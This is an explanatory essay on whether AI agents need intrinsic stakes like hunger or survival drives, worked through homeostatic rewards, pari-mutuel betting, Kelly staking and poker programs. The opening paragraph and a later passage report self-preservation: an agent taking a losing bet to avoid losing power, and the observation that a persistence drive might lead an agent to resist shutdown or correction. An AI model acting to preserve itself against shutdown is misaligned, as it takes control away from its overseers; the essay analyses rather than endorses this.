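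Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect agents that have experienced irreversible loss to avoid high-reward gambles they cannot undo, which would suit an owner worried about ruin. But survival pressure can have the opposite effect, as it should for a bird that expects to fall short of food. Suppose an agent has $1,000 and will lose its power supply unless it has $1,050 tonight. The only bet it can find has a 45% chance of winning $50 and a 55% chance of losing $50. The bet loses $5 on average, so an agent told simply to grow the money should refuse it, but an agent trying to stay switched on should take it, because refusing means certain shutdown. Christov-Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction.

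*AGI Needs Hunger*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that artificial general intelligence will need "artificial hunger", an internal pressure to obtain energy, before it can have real agency, self-directed learning and consciousness. It calls present AI systems "fundamentally unmotivated" because they optimise objectives that come from outside and feel no pressure to persist. The paper also offers design guidelines and makes predictions about future systems that it says are falsifiable.

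Of those three abilities, self-directed learning is the easiest to check. If an agent with no energy needs chose on its own to study rival bettors in order to win, that would be evidence against the thesis. A defender could reply that the learning was not truly self-directed because it served an outside objective, but this would save the thesis only by turning it into a claim about what to call the behaviour.

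A machine's needs can also conflict with its task. *Energentic Intelligence* (2025) proposes agents that optimise for staying viable rather than for completing tasks, and measures their intelligence by how well they persist when energy is scarce. A betting agent that stopped betting and kept running for years on little energy would score very well by that measure.

### The formula for a homeostatic reward

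In homeostatic reinforcement learning, designers give an agent a reward for bringing some internal quantity closer to a set point, the level at which it ought to stay. In the simplest version,

reward = |set point − level before| − |set point − level after|.

The bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, so a level above the set point is as bad as one the same distance below it. The table shows this for a robot whose battery has a set point of 80%.

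| Charge before | Charge after | Gap before | Gap after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70 | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| 75 | 95 | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| 70 | 60 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

In the first two rows, both robots gain the same amount of charge, but the depleted robot earns a reward of 20 and the nearly full one loses 10. This is roughly how an animal values food, since a meal is worth less to it when it has just eaten. A fixed reward per unit of charge would give both robots the same reward.

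A robot with several needs has to weigh them against one another. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes an agent whose internal model keeps its needs separate, so that a surplus of one cannot hide a shortage of another, but the agent must still choose its actions by a single criterion. A robot also has to weigh its needs against its task. Suppose the robot above is at 50% charge and can earn 100 points for a delivery, but only by running its battery flat. It would lose 50 points for the drop in charge, for a net gain of 50. Recharging to 80% instead would earn it 30. If nothing afterwards counts, it should make the delivery, even though it will never run again. If the delivery earns only 60 points, the net gain is 10, and it should recharge.

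The designer therefore sets the value of the robot's survival by choosing the numbers. If later deliveries also counted, the robot would have a reason to protect its battery even without the homeostatic reward.

### A stake or one more assigned goal

By itself, the homeostatic reward formula only assigns the robot a goal. The reward looks like an intrinsic stake because the robot earns it whether it is delivering parcels or betting on horses. But the formula would work the same way if "charge" were the number of red cars in a car park and the robot had to keep that number near 80. The robot would learn to let cars in and out without needing them. If the robot also has a stake, it must come from a physical fact about the robot, such as that it stops when the battery is flat.

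Froese and Ziemke say much the same about a robot that Parisi designed with two inputs to represent hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke consider its desire to drink a metaphor at best, because the inputs have meaning only for an observer. Enactivists are right that a machine does not become hungry just because one of its numbers is labelled "hunger".

A machine's physical need for energy has even less effect without the formula, because behaviour depends on a mechanism that responds to the need. A phone does nothing to prevent its battery from running out, just as the mice without AgRP neurons did too little to avoid starving.

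An experiment that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite shows the same for care. Two simulated agents each had to keep its internal state balanced to survive. An agent that could only observe its partner's condition did not help. It helped only when the designers made the partner's distance from its set point part of the agent's own drive. The paper treats this as the self expanding to include others. A simpler description is that the agents pursued what their reward measured, and that being vulnerable did not by itself make them care about each other.

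The origin of the mechanism cannot distinguish the robot from the mouse, because no mouse chose to have AgRP neurons either. The effect of removing the mechanism distinguishes them better. If a designer deletes the homeostatic reward, the robot loses a goal but still works perfectly well as long as somebody charges it, whereas a mouse without its AgRP neurons still needs to eat. Froese and Ziemke would say that this need makes eating the mouse's own goal, but their account, like Boudry's, identifies who benefits from the behaviour, not what causes it.

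### Objections from outside and inside the tradition

On the functional account, the delivery robot has two goals, and neither is more its own than the other. Bourgine and Stewart defended a similar position. They call a system cognitive if it uses what it senses to trigger actions that keep it within some limit. Their example is a robot that must keep moving around a table without falling off.

Froese and Ziemke reply that an experimenter could add a rule that the robot must stay on the left half of the table. Crossing the middle would then count as failure, although it makes no difference to the robot. This reply is convincing for a robot that only happens to stay on the left, but weaker for one that detects the line, turns back, and changes where it turns when the experimenter moves the line. The second robot passes the test Kenton and colleagues proposed, whether or not crossing would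 hurt it.

Sims takes a position between the two. He thinks until AI systems are concerned with their own maintenance, the tasks people set them will have meaning only for people. But he does not require a machine to be alive. Processes that do for the machine what an organism's processes do for the organism may be enough. That would leave open whether a well-designed battery system could qualify.

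Nave (2022), writing from inside the tradition in the Edinburgh doctoral thesis *Every body's gotta eat*, agrees that living things differ from machines in having goals of their own. But Nave argues that the usual definition, a network of precarious processes that sustain one another, is too weak because it does not capture how an organism's structure and activity depend on each other. Nave instead proposes "closure among constraints", where a constraint is a structure that channels a flow of matter or energy, as the walls of a blood vessel channel blood. In an organism, the flow also supplies what the body needs to rebuild the walls, which would disintegrate permanently if it stopped. Nave concludes that only a system that actively seeks energy to rebuild itself in this way has its own existence as its goal.

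By this standard the battery robot fails, because charging it rebuilds none of its parts. Nave makes a related criticism of the free energy principle, a mathematical theory in which organisms survive by staying in the states they expect to be in. Nave objects that the theory describes pendulums as well as people, and so misses the difference between a mechanism that stays stable and an agent that produces itself. Kiverstein and colleagues accept that it covers pendulums, but think it could still describe agency if one singles out systems that choose actions by their expected future effects. People who agree that goals require self-maintenance still disagree about what self-maintenance is, which makes it hard for an engineer to know when a machine has enough of it.

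### Whose goal it is and how well the agent bets

Suppose that Nave is right and the betting agent has no goals of its own. If a horse has a 30% chance of winning and a winning bet returns $4 for every $1 staked, a $1 bet returns 0.30 × $4 = $1.20 on average. That calculation is the same whether it is the agent or its owner who wants to make money, and so is the research needed to estimate the 30% chance.

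Among the enactive writers, Froese and Ziemke say that the limits they identify might not matter to engineers, only to researchers who want accurate models of natural minds. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe autonomy as a matter of "what a system is, rather than what it does", though they expect it to have clear consequences for behaviour. The main consequence Froese and Ziemke predict is that a machine that maintained its whole organisation, including the parts that do the maintaining, should recover from damage that would stop an ordinary robot. Di Paolo's earlier simulations gave some support to a modest version of this prediction. Robots that evolved to keep their neural activity within bounds could adapt to severe changes in their sensors or motors that they had never encountered.

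Robustness of that kind might help a betting agent keep working if it stopped receiving race results or the format of the odds changed, but it would not improve the agent's estimate of a horse's chances. An agent that had to earn its own electricity would make that estimate from the same records, and the theory gives no reason to expect a more accurate one.

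## A bettor in a pool of other bettors

Suppose an agent in a betting pool has only the goal "make this grow." We can calculate which bets serve that goal best to see whether the goal is enough to lead the agent to other bettors' mistakes. The calculation shows what a capable agent should do, but not whether a particular agent will work it out.

### How a pool pays

In pari-mutuel betting, all the money bet on a race goes into one pool. The operator keeps a share, called the takeout, and the people who backed the winner divide the rest in proportion to their stakes. Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, gives the example of a $1,000 pool with a 10% takeout, which leaves $900. Each dollar staked on the winner pays back $2 if bettors put a total of $450 on it, but only $1.50 if they put $600 on it.

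The average return on a dollar bet is therefore

return = chance of winning × (1 − takeout) / share of the pool,

where the share is the fraction of all the money that is on that horse. A bet makes money on average only if this number is above 1. An agent that knew a horse's chance exactly would still not know whether to back it, because the share depends on what everyone else has done.

If every horse's share of the pool equalled its chance of winning, every bet would lose the same percentage on average, equal to the takeout. A bettor in a pool can therefore profit only when other bettors have bet too much on some horses and too little on others. In roulette, one player's bets don't change another's payout, so a player who wanted to win would have no reason to study the other players.

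The agent also has to predict its rivals' bets, because the displayed odds can still change. In *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025) studied Japanese races from 2004 to 2023 and found that bettors typically place only about 25% of the money by 20 minutes before the start and nearly half in the last five minutes.

### Growth and ruin

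"Make this grow" could mean that the agent should have as much money as possible on average, or that its money should grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. These goals call for very different bets.

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and can bet on them at even money. If the tips are right 60% of the time, for example, staking everything on each bet gives the highest average result, about 6.2 times the starting money after ten bets. But the gambler has only a 0.6% chance of finishing with 1,024 times the starting money and a 99.4% chance of finishing with nothing. A gambler who keeps betting this way will eventually go broke with probability one.

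Kelly's alternative was to maximise the growth rate

G = lim (1/N) log(V_N / V_0),

where V_0 is the starting capital, V_N is the capital after N bets, and "lim" means the value G settles at as N grows. For a gambler who wins with probability w and always stakes a fraction f of the bankroll at even money, it comes to

G = w log(1 + f) + (1 − w) log(1 − f).

In natural logarithms, a growth rate of 0.01 means that money grows by about 1% per bet. With w = 0.6, the results are:

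| Share of bankroll staked | Average gain per bet | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.0150 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.0201 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.0024 |
| 100% | 20% | minus infinity |

The best stake is 20% of the bankroll, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. With larger stakes, the average gain keeps rising, but the bankroll grows more slowly and, at high enough stakes, shrinks, because recovering from a 40% loss takes a 67% gain.

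The last row shows why such a bettor avoids ruin. The logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so even a small chance of losing everything outweighs any possible prize. An agent that maximises the logarithm of its wealth will therefore always keep something back unless it is certain to win, and it doesn't need to fear being broke to do so.

Kelly makes the same point with a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and doesn't let him reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar on whatever has the highest average return. He may feel the same way about money as the cautious gambler, but his losses don't reduce what he can bet next week. Kelly also concedes that if the betting stops after a fixed number of rounds, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with being rich. An owner who wants the agent to bet on just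 ten races should therefore say how much risk is acceptable.

The protection depends on how accurate the agent's probabilities are. An agent that thinks its tips are right 70% of the time, when they are right only 60% of the time, will stake 40% of its bankroll and slowly lose money. In the formula its bankroll never reaches zero, but at a real track it can fall below the minimum bet.

### What the crowd's error is worth

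The growth rate can also put a value on rivals' mistakes. Suppose a pool has no takeout and the agent divides its whole bankroll among the horses in proportion to the chances it gives them. When a horse wins, the agent's wealth is multiplied by its own probability for that horse divided by the crowd's. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a betting test for language models, write the resulting growth rate as

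g = D(p*||q) − D(p*||p).

- g is the average growth in log wealth per race.
- p* is the true set of probabilities for the possible winners.
- q is the set implied by the odds, which in this pool is each horse's share of the money.
- p is the agent's own set.
- D(a||b), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far b is from a. For each horse, multiply its probability in a by the logarithm of that probability divided by its probability in b, and add up the results. The total is zero when the two sets match and positive otherwise.

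The first term therefore measures the crowd's error, and the second measures the agent's. The agent's money grows if the agent is closer to the truth than the crowd, even if it is not especially accurate.

Take a race with two horses. The crowd puts 80% of its money on the favourite and 20% on the outsider, but their true chances are 85% and 15%. An agent that knows this has a growth rate of

0.85 × ln(0.85/0.80) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.20) = 0.0084.

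With $1,000, it would have $1,062.50 after a win for the favourite and $750 after a win for the outsider. If it met the same situation repeatedly, its wealth would double in about 83 races. The outcome is sensitive to the agent's own estimate:

| Agent's estimate for the favourite | Growth per race |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0 |
| 83% | 0.0069 |
| 85% | 0.0084 |
| 88% | 0.0044 |
| 90% | −0.0039 |

An agent that notices the crowd's error but overcorrects to 90% loses money.

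In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, Aldous and Bruss (2020) obtain a similar result for two friends who bet against each other at the midpoint of their estimates and bet more when they disagree more. If neither friend's estimates are biased, the one with the smaller errors wins on average, by an amount proportional to the difference between their mean squared errors. Because the errors are squared, halving an error cuts its cost by three-quarters.

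Kelly showed that in a pool without takeout, the best policy is to bet according to one's own probabilities and ignore the odds. An agent could therefore profit from the crowd's mistakes by studying only horses. But studying the crowd can be an easier way to get good probabilities. An agent that knows from past races that horses with 80% of the money win 85% of the time can correct the odds without knowing anything about horses.

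### What the takeout does

With a takeout, the agent can no longer ignore the odds. At a takeout of 17%, the favourite in the example returns an average of 0.85 × 0.83 / 0.80, or about 0.88 per dollar staked, and the outsider returns about 0.62. Kelly showed that a bettor should place no bets when every average return is below 1, so the agent can use its knowledge only to decide not to bet. The bet on the favourite breaks even at a takeout of 1 − 0.80/0.85, or about 5.9%. If the takeout were 5%, the agent should stake only 5% of its bankroll, and its wealth would take about 2,900 races to double.

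These figures assume that the agent's own bet does not move the odds. In a $10,000 pool with $8,000 on the favourite and no takeout, a very small bet on the favourite returns an average of $1.06 per dollar. A $1,000 bet returns $1.04 per dollar, and a bet of about $3,300 only breaks even on average. An agent with a good strategy can therefore stop making a profit if its bets grow too large relative to the pool.

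### The favourite-longshot bias

Bettors make errors that an agent could predict. The best-documented is the favourite-longshot bias, in which people bet too much on longshots (outsiders) and too little on favourites. The psychologist Richard Griffith reported it in 1949. In *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) measured it using records of more than five million horse starts in American races from 1992 to 2001. Bets at odds of 100/1 or longer, where a winning dollar earns at least $100, lost about 61% of the money staked. Picking horses at random lost 23%, and always backing the favourite lost 5.5%.

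They found much the same pattern in Australia, Britain and studies going back half a century, but simple strategies didn't make a profit in any of their datasets. An agent that knew only about this bias could lose about three-quarters less than it would by betting at random, though it would still do better not to bet.

The takeout helps explain how such a well-known error can last. Kelly pointed out that when a horse's odds are too generous, bettors who notice will back it, which lowers the odds. They have no reason to back it when the error is smaller than the takeout, because the bet would still lose money on average.

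Economists disagree about the cause of the bias. Some think bettors understand the odds but enjoy risk, so they accept worse returns on longshots. Others think bettors overestimate small chances. Either theory can fit the returns on bets to win, so Snowberg and Wolfers tested both on exactas, which are bets on the first two horses in the right order. Bets on horses between 4/1 and 9/1 all lose about 18%, which suggests that bettors judge these horses' chances equally well. An exacta on a 4/1 horse and a 9/1 horse should therefore return about the same in either order if misjudged chances cause the bias, but less with the 9/1 horse first if a taste for risk does, because that order is riskier. Across the exotic bets they studied, the misjudgement theory predicted prices better.

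Whelan prefers an explanation by the economist Mukhtar Ali, in which the bettors are right on average but disagree with one another. Suppose the favourite in a two-horse race has a 70% chance of winning, and half the bettors think its chance is higher while half think it is lower. At fair odds, half would back each horse, but equal money on both horses would give them equal odds. The pool therefore settles between equal odds and fair odds, with too little money on the favourite. In Whelan's version, the average return on a horse is proportional to p/(p + σ), where p is the horse's true chance and σ is how far the most extreme opinions are from it. If σ is 0.1, this fraction is 0.9 for a horse with a 90% chance and 0.5 for one with a 10% chance.

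Hanyu and colleagues attribute the bias to private information that reaches the pool too late for anyone to react. In their Japanese data, bets on horses whose odds fell in the last five minutes returned more than bets on horses that ended at similar odds without a late fall. Earlier movements in the odds didn't predict returns. At the median odds, a 10% move in those five minutes was associated with about 14 times as large a difference in returns as a 10% difference in final odds. Bettors would find this hard to exploit because they can't see the whole move until betting has closed. Late bets as a whole made a profit in only 5.4% of races, compared with 3.9% for earlier bets.

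*Parallax and Tax* (Green, Lee and Rothschild, 2019) gives the explanation most useful to a betting agent. It reports that the bias is severe at some American tracks and absent at others, which is hard to explain by human nature alone. Tracks publish a forecast of each race's odds in the morning, and many of these forecasts make longshots look better than they are. Horses forecast at 30/1 had final odds longer than 50/1 on average. The tracks with the most misleading forecasts also had the most biased betting. An agent that learned what its rivals read before they bet could therefore predict their mistakes.

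Green and colleagues also describe how professional gamblers correct the error. Tracks give these gamblers large discounts, and late money goes disproportionately to favourites. In the two-horse example with a 17% takeout, a rebate of 12 cents per dollar staked would be just enough to make backing the favourite profitable. A professional can therefore profit from knowledge that earns an ordinary bettor nothing. In the researchers' model, however, competition between professionals removes their profit too, and the track ends up with the money.

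An agent that learned about the bias from books could also apply it where it doesn't hold. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examines 588 million trades on Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. Contracts bought for less than 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, though this estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. Contracts bought for 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar. But grouping related contracts by event and weighting each event equally changed the result for the cheap contracts to a gain of 4.1 cents per dollar. In sports, cheap contracts made money on both of the main measures, so an agent would have been wrong to avoid every longshot there.

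### Benter's system in Hong Kong

Two studies of Hong Kong racing, covering more than 5,000 races between them, found no favourite-longshot bias. Yet Hong Kong is where the gambler William Benter built the best-known computer betting system, described in his *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (2008). Bettors there could be free of the favourite-longshot bias and still make other errors. Johnson, Liu and Schnytzer found in *To What Extent do Investors in a Financial Market Anchor Their Judgments?* that Hong Kong bettors sometimes relied too heavily on evidence from earlier race meetings about the advantage of particular starting positions.

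*Searching for Positive Returns at the Track* had already used a statistical model, estimated from 200 races, to try to "detect and exploit the public's systematic errors". The model used features of the horse, the jockey and the race to predict each horse's chance relative to the others in the same race. The strategy that looked promising on races held back for testing avoided longshots and kept its bets too small to attract notice.

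Benter used a model of the same general type, but he combined its probabilities with those implied by the public's odds before betting. A simple way to do this is to multiply the two estimates for each horse, take the square root, and rescale the results so they add up to 1. If the agent's model gives the favourite in the two-horse example a 90% chance and the crowd gives it 80%, the combined estimate is 85.7%. Without a takeout, an agent that relied on its own 90% estimate would lose money, but one that used the combined estimate would have a growth rate of 0.0082, nearly as high as if it knew the true probabilities. In practice, the weight on each source should come from past races, since the crowd may deserve more or less trust than the model.

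Combining the model's estimates with the public odds works because other bettors know things that are missing from the model, such as how a horse looked before the race. Benter's system therefore used their bets as a source of information as well as profit, much as a stickleback learns where food is by watching other fish. An agent that studied only the other bettors' errors would lose this information.

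Grady and colleagues describe two changes that Benter made to Kelly's staking rule. He bet only a fraction of the recommended amount, in case his probabilities were wrong, and he limited his bets to allow for their effect on the odds. Benter had a financial stake in the outcome, which may well be why he spent years on the problem, but the calculation contains no term for that motive.

### The value of free information

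So far the agent has been given facts about the crowd, but it also needs a reason to look for them. The statistician I.J. Good gave one in 1967 when he proved that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, where utility is whatever the agent is trying to maximise. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024), Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had both anticipated the argument decades earlier.

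In symbols, with e for the possible findings, a for the available actions and EU for expected utility,

Σ P(e) × max EU(a given e) ≥ max EU(a).

On the left side, the agent learns the finding and then picks the best action for it, while on the right it has to pick one action for every case. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that learns the finding can still choose what it would have chosen without it. The left side is larger if some possible finding would lead the agent to a better choice.

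In the two-horse race with a 17% takeout, knowing that favourites win 85% of the time was not enough to justify a bet. But suppose these races come in two equally common kinds, one where the favourite has a 98% chance and one where it has a 72% chance, and the crowd bets 80/20 on both. The agent can read a free report to learn which kind it is facing. Backing the favourite in the first kind earns about 2 cents per dollar on average, and backing the outsider in the second earns about 16 cents. If the agent bets a dollar this way on every race, it makes an average of about 9 cents a race, whereas without the report its best choice was not to bet. A goal of making money therefore gives the agent a reason to seek the report, although nobody told it to.

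*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the theorem assumes the agent's actions don't affect the facts it is uncertain about, and that this assumption can fail in games. Rivals may change how they play if they know that someone has studied them. In a pool, other bettors can see the odds move after a large early bet and copy it. Hanyu and colleagues cite this as a reason for informed bettors to wait until the last minute to bet.

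Good's result has another exception, for agents whose beliefs are too vague to express as single probabilities. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the result does not extend to these agents under the existing theories of how they should decide. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) adds that free information can harm a very cautious agent of this kind if it has to act on what it learns. Being free to ignore a finding protects the agent, so an owner should be careful with an instruction such as "always bet on what your research shows".

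Good's agent also draws the correct conclusion from whatever it learns. A real agent may mistake a coincidence in ten years of results for a pattern, bet on it and lose. In that case the extra data made it worse off, but the same data would not have harmed a perfect reasoner.

### When the goal leads to studying rivals

Whether an agent told to make money should study its rivals' errors depends on five conditions:

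1. Its payoffs depend on what the rivals do.
2. Their errors last long enough for the agent to learn them and bet on them.
3. The research costs less than the extra money it brings in.
4. The agent has the data and the ability to find the errors.
5. No instruction, law or house rule forbids the strategy.

A pool always meets the first condition, and half a century of biased odds suggests that it can meet the second. The third depends heavily on the agent's bankroll. In the pool without takeout, a growth rate of 0.0084 is worth about $8.40 a race to an agent with $1,000, so research costing $20 a race would lose money. To an agent with $100,000, the same growth rate would be worth about $840 a race, if the pool is big enough to absorb the bets. An agent that ignores its rivals may therefore have correctly calculated that studying them would cost more than it earned.

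Failures of the fourth condition are harder to recognise from outside. An agent that doesn't use the crowd's odds may not have thought to, may lack past odds, or may have looked and found nothing useful. Grady and colleagues point out that a model can be more accurate than the public on average and still be unprofitable, because it may misjudge the particular bets it chooses. Experiments can test how language models handle this and whether they follow Kelly's staking rule.

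None of the five conditions requires the agent to have something of its own to lose. A threat of deletion would not change the crowd's error or the takeout. It might change how hard the agent searches, and it could change which bets are best, as it did for the agent that needed $1,050 to keep its power supply. Even when all five conditions hold, studying rivals is only one way to win. In some games, including two-player poker, a strategy can succeed without any knowledge of the particular opponent.

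## Poker programs

Poker players can win chips only from one another, but a program can win without studying its opponents. The two best-known programs, Libratus and Pluribus, beat professionals almost entirely this way, using strategies designed to be hard for anyone to beat. Other programs pursue the same goal of winning chips by finding and exploiting a particular opponent's mistakes.

All the programs below except one play Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the other players. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise. In the no-limit version, a player can bet any number of their chips, and betting all of them is called going all-in. Before seeing any cards, one player must make a fixed bet, the big blind, and another must bet half as much. Researchers usually measure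 winnings in big blinds.

### A strategy that cannot lose on average

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes equilibrium strategies as especially useful in two-player zero-sum games, where one player wins what the other loses. If the rules favour neither side, or the players take turns in each seat, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

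Suppose the two equilibrium strategies, A and B, break even against each other. By definition, an opponent facing A cannot do better than by playing B, so no opponent can profit against A on average. Since the game is zero-sum, the player using A cannot lose on average over many hands, though bad luck can still cost that player a lot in the short run.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random a third of the time. It requires no knowledge of the opponent, but on average it only breaks even. In poker, an equilibrium strategy can win on average because opponents can make mistakes that lose to it. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, "forfeit", that lost to the other three. An opponent who forfeited one round in ten would lose an average of 0.1 points a round to the equilibrium player, even if that player never noticed. Poker players can make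 many mistakes of this kind, such as folding an excellent hand. Other mistakes, such as playing rock too often in rock-paper-scissors, lose nothing against an equilibrium player.

### Exploiting a rival

Suppose a rival plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1.

| Move | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain per round |
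|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Paper | 1/2 | 1/4 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.25 |

Always playing paper gains 0.25 points a round, while equilibrium play gains nothing. To find this out, a player has to record the rival's moves, estimate how often each one comes up and work out the best response. The estimate can easily be wrong, because even a rival who chooses at random will play rock at least ten times in twenty rounds about 9% of the time.

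Exploitation also makes the exploiter predictable. A rival who notices the constant paper can switch to scissors and win every round, and each of those wins cancels the exploiter's profit from four earlier rounds. Brown and Sandholm say that moving away from equilibrium to exploit someone carries this risk except in certain restricted forms. They suggest a similar explanation for why people learned, with experience, to beat programs that had beaten top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2. The methods that trained those programs did not guarantee an equilibrium.

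### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Nobody can work out an equilibrium for poker by hand. Most strong programs have used counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program improves by playing against itself. "Regret" here is only a running total of how much more an action would have earned than the program's own play did. The method works as follows:

1. The program starts by choosing at random at every decision point.
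2. It simulates a hand against a copy of itself.
3. It goes back over one player's decisions and calculates what each alternative would have earned. It can do this because it knows both players' strategies.
4. For each action, it subtracts the average result of its current strategy at that point and adds the difference to the action's regret.
5. When it next reaches that point, it chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to the size of the regret.
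6. It repeats this for both players over a very large number of hands and averages all the strategies it has used.

In symbols, the regret for action a after T rounds is

R_T(a) = Σ [v_t(a) − v_t],

where v_t(a) is what the action would have earned in round t and v_t is the average result of the strategy in use. Suppose a program learning rock-paper-scissors meets paper in its first simulated round and rock in its second.

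| Round | Rival's move | Regret for rock | Regret for paper | Regret for scissors | Next strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper | −1 | 0 | 1 | Always scissors |
| 2 | Rock | 0 | 2 | 1 | Paper 2/3, scissors 1/3 |

The current strategy fluctuates, but the average approaches a third each. *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016) gives the general result for two-player zero-sum games. If neither player's average regret exceeds ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium, so neither player could gain more than 2ε by switching strategies.

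Poker has many decision points, and a player cannot see the opponent's cards, so the program uses the same strategy in all situations that look identical to the player. It weights the results in each situation by how likely the deal and the opponent's actions were to lead there, ignoring how likely the player's own actions were. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this lets the program keep learning about situations it rarely enters. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) explains that working on one decision point at a time is enough because reducing regret at every point also reduces it for the whole game, as long as players remember everything they have seen and done.

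None of these steps uses information about a real opponent. The program needs only the rules and the goal of winning as many chips as possible from a copy of itself that has the same goal.

### Libratus and Pluribus

A version of this method nearly solved two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes and there are about 10¹³ decision points. The no-limit game has about 10¹⁶¹, too many to visit even once. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes how Libratus instead started by solving a simplified game that treated similar hands and similar bets as the same, which gave it a "blueprint" for the whole game. In the later betting rounds, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the hand in progress. Pluribus extended the approach to six-player games.

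| Program | Opponents | Hands | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, 2017 | Four professionals, each playing it alone | 120,000 | 14.7 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Five professionals at its table | 10,000 | 4.8 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, 2019 | One professional at their table | 10,000 | 3.2 |

Libratus beat each of its four opponents individually. The evidence for Pluribus is weaker, because its win rate of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands had a standard error of 2.5, even after the researchers used a statistical method to remove some of the luck.

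Brown and Sandholm write that "to a first approximation" Libratus did not exploit its opponents, because doing so would have left it open to exploitation. But it did use their bets to find where its own strategy needed repair. Each day, as the professionals probed for weaknesses, it recorded which first-round bet sizes they used most as a group and which of these were far from any size in its blueprint. Overnight, it calculated responses to some of these sizes and added them to its strategy. The repairs worked against any opponent, though Brown and Sandholm call one kind "even exploitative" because it assumed that opponents would stick to the new bet size. Libratus used that kind only against opponents who mostly did.

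Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents. When planning ahead, it considered the same four ways for every player to continue: following Pluribus's own blueprint, or playing with a bias toward folding, calling or raising. The professionals saw a constant alias for each player, so they could track the habits of one another and of Pluribus.

With six players, even an exact equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game where each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, and if each player picks a point from a different one, they will not end up evenly spaced. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to build a program that consistently beat good players in practice, rather than one that played an equilibrium.

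In both matches, only the humans had anything at stake. The four professionals who played Libratus shared $200,000, partly according to their results. Those who faced Pluribus in groups of five earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, depending on how well they did. The matches don't show how much the money improved the professionals' play, but they show that a program with nothing to lose can play better than top professionals. Training made the program drop actions that scored badly, which someone who thinks agents need stakes could call a form of pressure. But this only selected among the program's choices and never threatened the program itself.

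### Programs that model their opponents

Other researchers have built programs that try to exploit particular opponents. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced the restricted Nash response, which limits the danger of trusting a model of the opponent too much. The program solves a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play as well as possible. The program gets no information about which kind of opponent it is facing. If p is 0, the solution is the ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1, it is the best response to the model.

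For the rival who favours rock, the method gives these answers:

| Probability that the rival follows the model (p) | Strategy | Gain per round if the rival follows it | Worst result per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The mixture of paper and rock earns two-thirds of the largest possible gain and risks only a third of the largest possible loss. In two-player Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues likewise found that their strategies were much more robust than simple best responses and still exploited the tendency they targeted. A program that chose among several of these strategies as it played did far better than one that chose among simple best responses.

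Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that existing methods for learning an opponent's habits needed too many hands to match human ability outside small games. A more recent program, *AlphaExploitem* (2026), uses a transformer, the kind of neural network in language models, to process the record of earlier hands. It won significantly more from several types of weak opponent and remained competitive against equilibrium strategies. But the researchers hand-coded those weak opponents, and a professional's mistakes are probably harder to find and less likely to last.

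### Language models at the poker table

The designers of these programs decided in advance whether to include opponent modelling. A language model trained on text about poker could model its opponents without being designed to, so its play is a better test of whether the goal alone leads an agent to do so.

The largest test is in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Ten models available in February 2026 played 900,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, 20,000 for each pair. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair played every series of deals twice, swapping cards the second time. The models played in blocks of 100 hands and could read the full history of the current block, including the opponent's cards in every earlier hand.

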